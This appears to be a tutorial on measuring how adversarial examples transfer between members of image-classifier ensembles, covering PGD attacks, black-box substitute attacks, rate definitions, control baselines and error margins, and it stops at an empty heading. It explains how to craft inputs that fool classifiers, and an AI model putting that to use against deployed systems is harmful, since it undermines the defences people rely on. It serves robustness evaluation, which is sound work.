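# Measuring how adversarial attacks transfer between the members of a neural network ensemble

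## Adversarial examples, ensembles and the reason for a cross-model test

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A neural network ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, called its members or sub-models, into one prediction. Researchers have proposed ensembles as a defence against adversarial examples because a change that fools one member may not fool the others. A cross-model attack matrix tests this directly. To build one, researchers make adversarial examples against each member, try them on every member, and record how often each member fails.

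### How an attack on a classifier works

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, returns a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss measures how wrong that output is. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This input gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would raise the loss, and how steeply.

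Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a class they had chosen, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried. In one figure, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a column of altered photographs "ostrich".

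Part of the reason such small changes suffice is arithmetic, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out for a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have average magnitude m. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output increases by ε·m·n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of pixels, and images have thousands. They claimed that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

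A test of robustness must limit how much the attacker can change an image, because an attacker with no limit could replace the picture entirely. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can shift each by a little more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. The limit is called the attack budget, ε. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every red, green and blue value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

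That reading of 8/255 assumes the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the total change. The two norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders, so a budget is hard to interpret without its norm. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Flipping a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms, which is far over the ℓ∞ budget but smaller than the first perturbation in ℓ2.

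The attack that most ensemble studies use is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Bring any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit, then return to step 2.

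In symbols, x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y))), where L is the loss, y the correct label and Π the return to the allowed range in step 4. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 levels and α to 2, and used 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, which is a large part of why PGD became the default.

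The attack above is untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, so it lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. This difference matters a good deal when examples made against one model are used against another.

### White-box attacks and transfer attacks

PGD needs gradients, which require access to the model. An attack that uses the target's own architecture and weights is called a white-box attack. Without them, an attacker can build a substitute model, run PGD on it, and submit the result to the real target, hoping to fool it too. This is a black-box transfer attack. The overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes two ways to get a substitute. The attacker can train one on their own data and rely somewhat on luck, or send inputs to the target and train the substitute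 to copy its answers. The second method succeeds more often as the copy improves. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that this method needed only 800 queries to make a commercial Amazon classifier misclassify 96.19% of the adversarial inputs and a Google one 88.94%.

The choice of substitute can determine whether an attack appears to work. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand PGD, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Running 7-step PGD on the network itself lowered its accuracy to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% on images made by running the same attack on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on images made using a copy with ordinary training.

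Recent measurements show the same spread across architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made examples against ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using a ten-step gradient attack with a budget of 16/255. The examples fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. Adding momentum to the attack, so that each step keeps some of the direction of earlier ones, raised the rates on VGG-16 and the transformer to 57.9% and 14.5%. The rate on ResNet-50 had almost no room to rise. A transfer rate thus depends on both the pair of models and the attack, and a stronger attack can raise it a lot without raising the self-attack rate.

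### The case for an ensemble

People usually use ensembles to improve accuracy, and did so before adversarial examples became a concern. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 whose error rates were 8.30%, 8.52% and 8.67%. Averaging the networks' outputs reduced the error rate to 6.78%.

Averaging the members' probabilities is the most common aggregation rule. Majority voting counts only each member's top choice, and a third rule picks one member at random for each input. These rules can disagree on the same outputs. Suppose two members give the correct class 0.55 and a wrong class 0.45, while a third, which an attacker has fooled, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. A majority vote returns the correct class. Averaging gives the correct class about 0.38 and the wrong class 0.62, so one badly fooled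 member is enough to make the ensemble wrong. Picking a member at random returns the wrong class a third of the time.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, give the argument for ensembles as a defence in its clearest form. For a single network, consider the set of perturbations that fool it; the attacker can use anything in that set. Against an ensemble of three, the attacker needs a perturbation that fools more than one member, which means one from the region where the members' sets overlap. If training can push the sets apart, the overlap shrinks and the attacker has fewer directions to choose from. (The averaging example shows that "more than one" is a simplification.)

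An ensemble is attractive because no member has to be robust on its own. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with adversarial training, the main alternative, in which a network trains on adversarial examples made against itself. Adversarial training works, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% after training against PGD. An ensemble of ordinary networks, each fragile but with different weaknesses, might avoid most of that loss.

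The argument assumes that the members fail on different perturbations, and that the attacker cannot search for shared failures directly by optimising one input against all the members at once. A cross-model matrix provides evidence on the first assumption, and an early result gave reason to doubt that it holds by default. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each with a different random seed, and combined them into an ensemble. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on adversarial examples aimed at all twelve networks and 87.9% on examples aimed at only one. Targeting a single network lowered the error rate by only about three percentage points, so using different random seeds gave almost no protection.

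### From tables between models to tables within an ensemble

Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial example", also tabulated attacks across models. They trained six digit classifiers, made examples against each, and tested all six on every set. Each model misclassified all the examples made against it, because the researchers had enlarged the distortions until it did. Error rates on examples made against other models ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

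Some of those figures need careful reading. A second linear classifier got 87.1% of the examples made against the first wrong, while the first got only 11.7% of those made against the second wrong. The examples made against the first had larger distortions, so the gap between the two rates is not a fair measure of asymmetry. The first classifier also already got 10% of the unaltered images wrong, so very little transferred to it from the second.

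They also tested whether transfer depends on shared training data, and found that separate data reduced it but did not eliminate it. They trained two networks of the same design on different halves of MNIST. Of the adversarial examples made for one network, 5.9% fooled the other, and 8.2% did so in the opposite direction. Enlarging the same distortions by a little over half restored much of the transfer, raising the rates to 43% and 27%, while random noise of that larger size caused errors on under 3% of images.

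Papernot and colleagues built their experiment around the matrix. They split the MNIST training set into five disjoint parts and, for each of five machine-learning techniques, trained one model on each part and drew up a five-by-five matrix. Among the deep neural networks, at least 49% of the examples made against one model fooled each of the others. A further matrix compared the techniques with one another and had an extra column for a majority-vote ensemble of one model of each kind. Examples made against the logistic regression model, the simplest of the group, fooled this ensemble 44.14% of the time, the highest rate for any source. The ensemble had no row because the researchers had no method for making examples against it as a whole, so they tested it only with examples made against other models.

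In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved from these small problems with small images to ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested five large networks. They used 100 images that all five networks classified correctly, so that ordinary mistakes would not count as transfer. Their table reports accuracy, so a low number means a successful attack. Accuracy was 0% on the network used to create the attack and 5% to 39% on the others, which means transfer rates of 61% to 95%. Targeted attacks rarely transferred. The source network gave the attacker's chosen label every time, but the other networks gave it at most 4% of the time. Two networks can therefore both misclassify an image but give it different labels, which matters for an ensemble that votes.

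The untargeted rates also come from large perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels out of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits that change to at most 8 levels, so the same rates can't be assumed to hold at the smaller budgets that later ensemble studies often use.

All this work used separate models and asked how much an attacker could do to a model they could not see. In 2019, defence papers applied the same question to the members of a single ensemble. Pang and colleagues made examples against each of three networks, using PGD and a momentum variant at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), and tested them on all three. They did this for ensembles trained with and without a method meant to make the members differ. Kariyappa and Qureshi had the same aim that year but did not tabulate transfer between members. They measured how closely the members' input gradients aligned,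 then attacked the ensemble from a separately trained substitute. Yang and colleagues later built low transfer between members into the training objective, arguing that earlier measures of diversity had left the members with shared weaknesses.

The matrix below is an example for a three-member ensemble, with invented numbers. Each row is a source member, which the examples were made against, and each column is a member they were tested on.

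| Invented success rates | Tried on member 1 | Tried on member 2 | Tried on member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made against member 1 | 98% | 62% | 15% |
| Made against member 2 | 55% | 97% | 12% |
| Made against member 3 | 21% | 18% | 99% |

The diagonal entries (98%, 97% and 99%) are self-attack rates, and they show that each member fails on nearly every example made against it. The other six are transfer rates. In the first row, member 2 got 62% of member 1's examples wrong. In the second row, member 1 got 55% of member 2's examples wrong; the two rates need not match. Members 1 and 2 evidently share a weakness that member 3 mostly lacks. Since the examples in the first row fooled member 1 on 98% of images and member 2 on 62%, at least 60% of them must have fooled both. On those images, a majority vote is wrong whenever members 1 and 2 choose the same wrong class, even if member 3 classifies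 them correctly.

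## How to build the cross-model attack matrix

An ensemble of K members needs K attacks, one per source member, and K² evaluations, because every member classifies every set of examples. Each attack is ordinary PGD. Most mistakes come from choosing which inputs to use, which of several attempts to save, and what to divide by.

### The procedure

1. Run every member on the unaltered test set, keep the inputs that all of them classify correctly, and draw N of these at random.
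2. Fix the attack budget, norm, loss, step size, number of steps and number of random restarts, and use the same values for every source member.
3. Attack each member alone, using only that member's gradients. If there are several restarts, keep the attempt that gives the source member the highest loss.
4. Save one example per input and source member as an image file.
5. With a separate script, load the saved files and run all K members on each.
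6. Store the label that each member gives to each example, then compute the averages.

In pseudocode, with F[k] standing for member k:

```
# Script 1: choose inputs and attack
pool = inputs (x, y) in the test set where F[k](x) = y for every k
x[1..N], y[1..N] = N inputs drawn at random from pool
for i in 1..K:                          # source member
    for n in 1..N:
        for r in 1..restarts:
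            attempt[r] = PGD(F[i], x[n], y[n], settings, seed = r)
        best = the attempt with the highest loss on F[i]
        save best as examples/i/n.png

# Script 2: score
for i in 1..K:                          # source member
    for j in 1..K:                      # tested member
        for n in 1..N:
            x_adv = load examples/i/n.png
            check that x_adv is within the budget of x[n]
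            label[i][j][n] = F[j](x_adv)
            wrong[i][j][n] = 1 if label[i][j][n] != y[n], else 0
        matrix[i][j] = mean of wrong[i][j][1..N]
```

Yang and colleagues give example settings from their test of whether their training method, DVERGE, had reduced transfer between members. They drew 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that all members classified correctly, and attacked each member with untargeted PGD for 50 steps from each of five random starting points. The budget was 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 8/255, and each step moved a pixel value by a fifth of the budget. Fifty steps are enough for a value to cross its whole allowed range five times.

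Nearly all the computing time goes into the attacks. With three members, these settings take 3 × 1,000 × 5 × 50 = 750,000 gradient computations, while scoring takes 3 × 3 × 1,000 = 9,000 predictions. The imbalance also holds for much larger groups. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested 60 detectors of deepfakes (images of people that AI has generated or altered) and attacked 2,000 images on each detector with two methods. This produced 240,000 adversarial images and, for each method, 3,600 pairings of a source with a tested detector. One method took 100 steps per image and averaged the gradient over 10 randomly transformed copies at each step. It therefore needed 120 million gradient computations, while scoring its results took 7.2 million predictions.

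### Choices that change the numbers

The filter in step 1 keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count and makes the entries comparable, because they all describe the same inputs. But it also discards every input that any member misclassifies, so it discards more as the group grows. If three members each classified 91% of images correctly and made their mistakes independently, 75% of the images would remain. With 60 such members, fewer than 1% would. Real mistakes overlap, so the loss is smaller, but the remaining images are still the easy ones, and transfer rates on them probably understate the rates on typical inputs.

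Mamede and colleagues filter each column separately, counting only the images that the tested detector got right before the attack. This keeps more images, but each column then covers a slightly different set. For a small ensemble, using one common set of images that every member got right is simpler and loses few images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 500 inputs that all the compared systems got right.

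Equal settings matter because a larger budget tends to increase the transfer shown in a row, whatever the members have in common, as happened with the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues. Even with equal settings, PGD may stop before it finds the worst input it can for one member, which may make that member's whole row too low. Rerunning the attack with many more steps will reveal this. When Yang and colleagues went from 50 steps to 1,000 in attacks on whole ensembles, accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points, so 50 steps had been enough.

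If the attack uses five restarts, the choice among the five attempts must depend on the source member alone, because the attacker in a transfer test cannot see the tested member. An alternative is to count a transfer whenever any of the five attempts fools the tested member. This measures how often an attacker with five tries succeeds, and the resulting rate is always at least as high. Either count is defensible if the paper states which one it used. In a separate test against outside attackers, Yang and colleagues chose the harsher kind of count. They made 30 adversarial versions of each image, and the ensemble had to classify all 30 correctly.

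Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving examples in a standard image format before scoring them, because attacks work with fractional pixel values that ordinary image files cannot hold. They accept PNG or JPG, but PNG is safer because JPG compression changes the pixel values again. Rounding can also push a change over the budget. A limit of 0.03 equals 7.65 levels out of 255, so a pixel change at the limit rounds to 8 levels, or 0.0314. Setting the budget to exactly 8/255 avoids this problem. Saved files also make the matrix easier to extend, since adding a member to an ensemble of K takes one new attack and 2K + 1 new scorings, without rerunning the old attacks.

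The separate scoring script catches errors that an attack script can hide. For example, two members may need pixel values on different scales. The attack script may pass images scaled for the first member to the second unchanged, and the second will then fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. Some networks also behave differently if left in training mode instead of evaluation mode. The scoring script will catch both faults if it loads each member afresh and first confirms that the member still labels all the unaltered images correctly. As another check, the self-attack rates on the diagonal should match those from the attack script, apart from small losses to rounding.

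Storing the predicted labels as well as the averages takes almost no extra space. With the labels, you can tell whether two members made the same mistake on an input or different ones, and count the inputs on which several members fail together.

### Three definitions of an entry

Researchers do not all divide by the same number when they compute an entry. Let w_ij(n) equal 1 if member j misclassifies the example made from input n against member i, and 0 otherwise. Then w_ii(n) records whether the example fooled its own source. For N inputs that all members classify correctly, the three definitions in use are:

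- success over all inputs: A_ij = Σₙ w_ij(n) / N
- success among inputs that fooled the source: C_ij = Σₙ w_ii(n)·w_ij(n) / Σₙ w_ii(n)
- joint success: J_ij = Σₙ w_ii(n)·w_ij(n) / N

The pseudocode above computes success over all inputs, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues report the same quantity. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) uses the conditional rate C_ij, and *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports it alongside the plain error rate. Joint success comes from *TRS* (2021), which proposes a way to train ensembles for low transfer. This measure counts an input only if both models classify the original correctly and both misclassify the adversarial version. For targeted attacks, the *TRS* and *LOTOS* definitions replace "misclassify" with "give the attacker's chosen label".

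Since J_ij = A_ii × C_ij, joint success can be low either because the attack rarely fools the source or because its successes rarely transfer to the target. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prefer the conditional rate, C_ij, because it isolates transfer. They object that the joint rate also depends on the accuracy of both models and on how well the attack works against the source. Filtering the inputs removes the dependence on accuracy but not on the attack's success against the source.

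A paper may not make clear which rate it reports. Yang and colleagues first describe their entries as the success rate of examples made on one member and tried on another, which is A_ij, but later as the share of examples successful on the source that also succeed on the target, which is C_ij. The difference is small when self-attack rates are close to 100%, but it can be large when the source is robust. The invented counts below show both cases.

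| Invented counts for 1,000 inputs | Weak source | Robust source |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled the source | 980 | 450 |
| Examples that fooled the tested member | 490 | 180 |
| Examples that fooled both | 485 | 171 |
| Success over all inputs | 49.0% | 18.0% |
| Success among inputs that fooled the source | 49.5% | 38.0% |
| Joint success | 48.5% | 17.1% |

The three definitions give rates within one percentage point of each other for the weak source, because nearly every example fooled that model. For the robust source, the conditional rate is more than twice the other two.

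Most of the apparent drop in transfer from 49% to 18% comes from the robust source being harder to attack, so the 18% entry doesn't by itself show that the source and the tested member have little in common. The attack failed to fool the source on 550 of the 1,000 inputs. Of the 450 examples that did fool it, 171 (38%) also fooled the tested member. Between the two cases, success over all inputs falls by almost two thirds, but the conditional rate, which counts only examples that fooled the source, falls by less than a quarter. Anyone who makes an ensemble's members more robust and then reports that transfer between them has fallen may be reporting the same improvement twice. A better attack on the source could also turn many of the 550 failures into successes and raise the 18%.

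The conditional rate also has a weakness, because the 450 inputs on which a robust source fails may be hard for any member. In the example, the tested member fell for 38% of them but for only 9 of the other 550. This gap is partly because the attack produced no useful perturbation for the 550, but those images may also be easier, and the two effects can't be separated using these counts. The overall rate of 18% is the right figure for a defender who wants to know how often this attack succeeds, while the 38% is more useful, with some caution, for judging whether two members share weaknesses. It is best to report both, along with the number of inputs behind each.

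The same problem arises in measured data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues took four adversarially trained image classifiers of different designs and ran PGD on each with a budget of 4/255. The entries below are success rates over all inputs.

| Measured success rates | Tried on ResNet-50 | Tried on ConvNeXt-B | Tried on ViT-B | Tried on Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made against ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
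| Made against ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Made against ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Made against Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

Examples made against ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 at similar rates, 6.8% and 7.4%. But they fooled the models they were made against at different rates, 14.2% for ConvNeXt-B and 42.0% for ViT-B. So at most 48% (6.8 divided by 14.2) of the examples that fooled ConvNeXt-B can also have fooled ResNet-50, compared with at most 18% (7.4 divided by 42.0) for ViT-B. The actual shares could be anywhere up to these limits, and calculating them requires the per-input results.

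Wang, Zheng and colleagues correct instead for the tested model's robustness, by dividing each transfer rate by that model's self-attack rate. Examples made against Swin-B fooled ViT-B 13.6% of the time and ConvNeXt-B 2.2% of the time, a sixfold difference. Dividing by the tested models' self-attack rates, 42.0% and 14.2%, gives 32% and 15%, about a twofold difference. The correction is useful when a column is low because the tested member resists all attacks. But because the two rates come from different adversarial examples, the result is not a share of any set of inputs and can exceed 100%.

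A transfer rate over all inputs can be higher than the self-attack rate in its row. The researchers repeated the test with OPS, an attack designed to transfer well, which applies random transformations and perturbations while it computes gradients. Of the OPS examples made against ConvNeXt-B, 4.4% fooled ConvNeXt-B and 9.6% fooled ViT-B. So more than half of the examples that fooled ViT-B had failed against ConvNeXt-B. These are real failures of ViT-B and belong in the all-input rate, but the conditional and joint rates leave them out.

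### Reporting conventions that mislead

Some matrices show accuracy instead of attack success rate. Pang and colleagues use both in one figure. Their matrices for untargeted attacks show the tested network's accuracy, and those for targeted attacks show the attacker's success rate, so a high number has opposite meanings. Subtracting the accuracy from 100 gives an error rate, which equals the success rate only if the tested network classified every unaltered image correctly.

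Unless the matrix is limited to images that the tested model classified correctly before the attack, clean errors count as transfers. The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues computes success over all adversarial examples, whether or not the tested model classified the originals correctly. One adversarially trained model has an untargeted failure rate of 40.0% under the single-step fast gradient sign method and 39.7% under its ten-step version. The strongest attack of the same family raises this only to 47.6%, but raises the rate on an ordinary vision transformer from 7.5% to 68.4%. The adversarially trained model almost never gives a label that the attacker chose, with a targeted rate of 0.3% or less for every attack but one. A likely explanation is that it misclassifies close to 40% of the unaltered images and that most of these attacks add almost no errors.

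When a paper gives the tested model's clean error rate e and its error rate E under attack, (E − e)/(1 − e) estimates the attack's success rate on images the model originally classified correctly. This assumes that the attack doesn't correct any of the model's mistakes. For example, if the clean error rate were 39% and the error rate under attack were 40.6%, the estimated success rate would be only 2.6%.

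The denominator can also change within one paper. Yang and colleagues measured transfer between members on images that every member classified correctly, but measured the robustness of whole ensembles on 1,000 test images chosen without that condition. Their three-member DVERGE ensemble classified 91.3% of unaltered images correctly, so its error rate is 8.7% before any attack. The ensemble error rates are therefore not directly comparable with entries in the matrix.

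The matrix's rows and columns need explicit labels. Pang et al. and Yang et al. both put source members in the rows and tested members in the columns. A reader who swaps the two will mistake a member that is easy to fool for one that produces transferable examples. In the measured matrix above, for instance, ConvNeXt-B has low values in its column because it resists examples made against the other members, but its row is unremarkable. The labels "made against" and "tried on" are harder to misread than "source" and "target", especially since "target" can also mean the label that a targeted attack aims for.

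The diagonal does not always hold self-attack rates. In a table by Liu and colleagues, row i gives results for examples made against an ensemble of every model except model i, so only the diagonal entry measures transfer to a model the attacker did not use. The off-diagonal entries show how the examples did on models the attack had optimised against.

Targeted rates are usually far lower than untargeted ones, so a matrix of targeted rates can make an ensemble look diverse when it is not. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made examples against an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on three other ordinary classifiers. On average, OPS fooled the three 71.9% of the time but made them give the chosen label only 11.7% of the time. The averages for PGD were 6.2% and 0.0%, although targeted PGD succeeded 99.4% of the time on ResNet-50 itself. Even when Liu and colleagues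 counted a success whenever the chosen label was among a model's five most likely classes, the highest rate they found was 10%. The labels stored in step 6 can also be used to find the targeted examples that caused some other mistake, so both rates can be reported from the same examples.

### Control rows

Transfer rates need baselines for comparison. Adding four rows and one column to the matrix provides most of them, and the first two of these rows can be filled in without running an attack.

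The simplest row contains the unaltered images, saved and reloaded in the same way as the adversarial ones. Every entry in this row should be 0% on filtered inputs, and any other value suggests a fault in the scoring script.

A row of random noise tests whether the size of the perturbation explains the failures. For an ℓ∞ budget, the noise can shift each pixel value up or down by ε at random, which matches the largest change PGD could make in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. If 3% of noisy images fool a member, a transfer rate of 5% is weak evidence of a shared weakness. Liu and colleagues similarly added Gaussian noise to their 100 test images and found that it could not produce any targeted successes.

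The noise row helps address a concern that Wang, Zheng and colleagues raise about large budgets. They argue that a perturbation at 16/255 may damage the image enough to lower accuracy on many models, even if the models share no particular weakness, so they prefer 4/255 for untargeted tests. A smaller budget reduces this risk, but it doesn't measure how much of the transfer rate at 16/255 came from general damage. Noise at 16/255 would give at least a partial estimate, though PGD concentrates its changes where they affect the source model most and could therefore spoil an image more than noise of equal size.

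A third control row uses examples made against a model outside the ensemble. Training can teach the members to resist only one another's examples, in which case low off-diagonal rates would be weak evidence that they resist examples from elsewhere. At least one outside model should be trained in the same way as the ensemble, since an attacker may know the method and copy it. Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of outside model at a budget of 0.03. Their three-member DVERGE ensemble was 51.0% accurate on examples made against ordinary ensembles and 23.8% accurate on examples made against separately trained DVERGE ensembles.

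The last row and the extra column are for the ensemble as a whole. The column comes from running the saved examples through the complete ensemble, including its aggregation rule. Papernot and colleagues included such a column for their majority vote. The row comes from attacking the ensemble's own output and testing the results on each member and on the ensemble. If the ensemble averages probabilities, PGD can raise the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction. A majority vote is harder to attack because a small change to the input usually leaves the vote count the same, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can instead raise the members' average loss and check the actual vote at the end. If the ensemble picks one member at random for each input, the score should be averaged over all possible picks.

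Each step of an attack on the whole ensemble requires a gradient from all K members, so that row takes as much computation as the K single-member rows combined. Adding a row for an outside model of similar size brings the total to about 2K + 1 single-member attacks. For three members, that is about seven attacks instead of three.

Comparing the outside row with the whole-ensemble row can also reveal a faulty attack. An attacker with full access to the ensemble should do at least as well as one without it. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for an eight-member ensemble trained with the method of Pang and colleagues. At a budget of 0.02, its accuracy was 4.9% when PGD attacked it directly and 0.4% on examples made against outside ensembles. They suggest that the training may have caused gradient masking, where the gradients no longer lead an attack to nearby adversarial examples. The comparison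 slightly favours the outside attacker, who had 30 versions of each image to try, while the direct attack had five random starts. A reversal like this is still a reason to distrust the direct attack and try a stronger one.

### Sampling error and repeated training

Each entry in the matrix is a proportion measured on a limited number of inputs. If the rate is p and the number of inputs is N, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). The margin is about ±1.4 percentage points for a rate of 5% on 1,000 inputs, and about ±8.7 points for a rate of 50% on 128 inputs. A test on 128 inputs can therefore distinguish 15% from 60%, but not 50% from 55%. The formula fails when no example transfers, because it gives a margin of zero, although zero successes in 1,000 inputs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

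Conditional rates have wider margins of error because they are computed from fewer inputs. In the worked example with the robust source, the all-input rate is 18.0% ± 2.4 points, and the conditional rate, computed from 450 inputs, is 38.0% ± 4.5 points.

Comparisons between entries can be more precise than these margins suggest, because all entries use the same inputs. Suppose one source's examples fool a member on 200 of 1,000 inputs, another source's fool it on 170, and 160 inputs appear in both groups. If the two rates came from separate samples, the margin on their 3-point difference would be ±3.4 points, so the gap could be chance. But the two sources gave different results on only 50 inputs, with the first alone succeeding on 40 and the second alone on 10. The margin calculated from these 50 inputs is about ±1.4 points, so the gap is clearly larger than chance. This calculation requires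 the per-input results.

These margins describe one set of trained networks and don't cover variation between training runs. Training the same ensemble again with different random seeds will produce a different matrix, so a claim about a training method needs several complete ensembles. Yang and colleagues averaged their results for whole ensembles over three runs and plotted the standard deviations. DVERGE varied a little more than the other methods. They suspect this is because it picks a network layer at random in each round of training, including the last.

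Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation. If the average transfer rates in three runs were 4%, 6% and 11%, the mean would be 7% with a 95% margin of about ±9 points, using the t-distribution. When all the members have the same design, member 1 in one run has no particular connection to member 1 in another, so averaging the matrices entry by entry makes no sense. It is better to compare a summary of each run, such as the mean and the highest off-diagonal rate. Entry-by-entry averages make sense if each position always holds the same architecture.

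In a large group of different models, the variation between models can provide an error estimate. Mamede and colleagues measured 3,540 transfer rates for each attack, but these are not independent. Each detector appears in 118 of them, 59 times as the source and 59 times as the tested detector, so one unusual detector can shift many entries at once. The researchers removed each detector in turn, deleting both its row and its column, and recalculated the statistic of interest. If θ₍ₖ₎ is the value without detector k and θ̄ is the mean of these values, the standard error is √((K − 1)/K · Σₖ(θ₍ₖ₎ − θ̄)²). This method works for 60 models, but removing one member of a three-member ensemble leaves only two transfer rates, so repeated training is the only practical way to estimate the variation there.

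## What self-attack results show and what they miss

Ordinary networks have self-attack rates close to 100% at the usual perturbation budgets, so the diagonal is of little use for comparing two ensembles. The invented matrices below have the same diagonal.

| Invented success rates | Tried on member 1 | Tried on member 2 | Tried on member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A, made against member 1 | 98% | 4% | 6% |
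| Ensemble A, made against member 2 | 5% | 97% | 3% |
| Ensemble A, made against member 3 | 6% | 4% | 99% |
| Ensemble B, made against member 1 | 98% | 91% | 88% |
| Ensemble B, made against member 2 | 90% | 97% | 93% |
| Ensemble B, made against member 3 | 89% | 92% | 99% |

If each ensemble takes a majority vote on the examples made against member 1, ensemble A's vote can go wrong only if member 2 or member 3 also fails, which happens on at most 10% of the images (4% plus 6%). In ensemble B, members 1 and 2 fail together on at least 89% of the images. The diagonal doesn't show this difference because each of its entries involves only one member.

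A high self-attack success rate shows that the member is vulnerable, provided that the attack stayed within its budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) describes a budget bug in an earlier version of its attack on a defence that combines the intermediate layers of one network. The attack ran in stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a pixel value could have changed by up to k × 8/255. The budget check in the scoring script above would catch this error.

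When self-attack success rates on the diagonal are near 100%, lowering the perturbation budget makes them more informative. In tests by Yang and colleagues, direct PGD attacks with a budget of 0.03 reduced accuracy to 0% for two of their three-member ensembles, one with ordinary training and one trained with ADP, the diversity method of Pang and colleagues. At 0.01, the accuracies were 1.1% and 9.3%, respectively. These figures are for whole ensembles, but a smaller budget can reveal differences between single members in the same way.

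### Two explanations for a low rate

A low self-attack rate is harder to interpret. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is too weak to find existing adversarial examples.

Yang and colleagues reported such a result. DVERGE trains each member on images that exploit features the other members have learned. When the researchers took those features from a single layer, using an early one gave noticeably lower self-attack rates at a budget of 0.01, which they call surprising and in need of further study. Some of the improvement was probably real, because on examples made against outside ensembles at 0.03, one early-layer version was 50.7% accurate and a late-layer version 32.8%. Those attacks did not use the defended ensemble's gradients, so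 faulty gradients can't explain the gap. Lower transfer between members can't explain it either, because the late-layer version had less transfer.

A low self-attack success rate often overstates a model's robustness. The usual cause is gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from the attack without removing them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on standard attacks being unable to use their gradients. Attacks adapted to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part.

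### How gradients become useless

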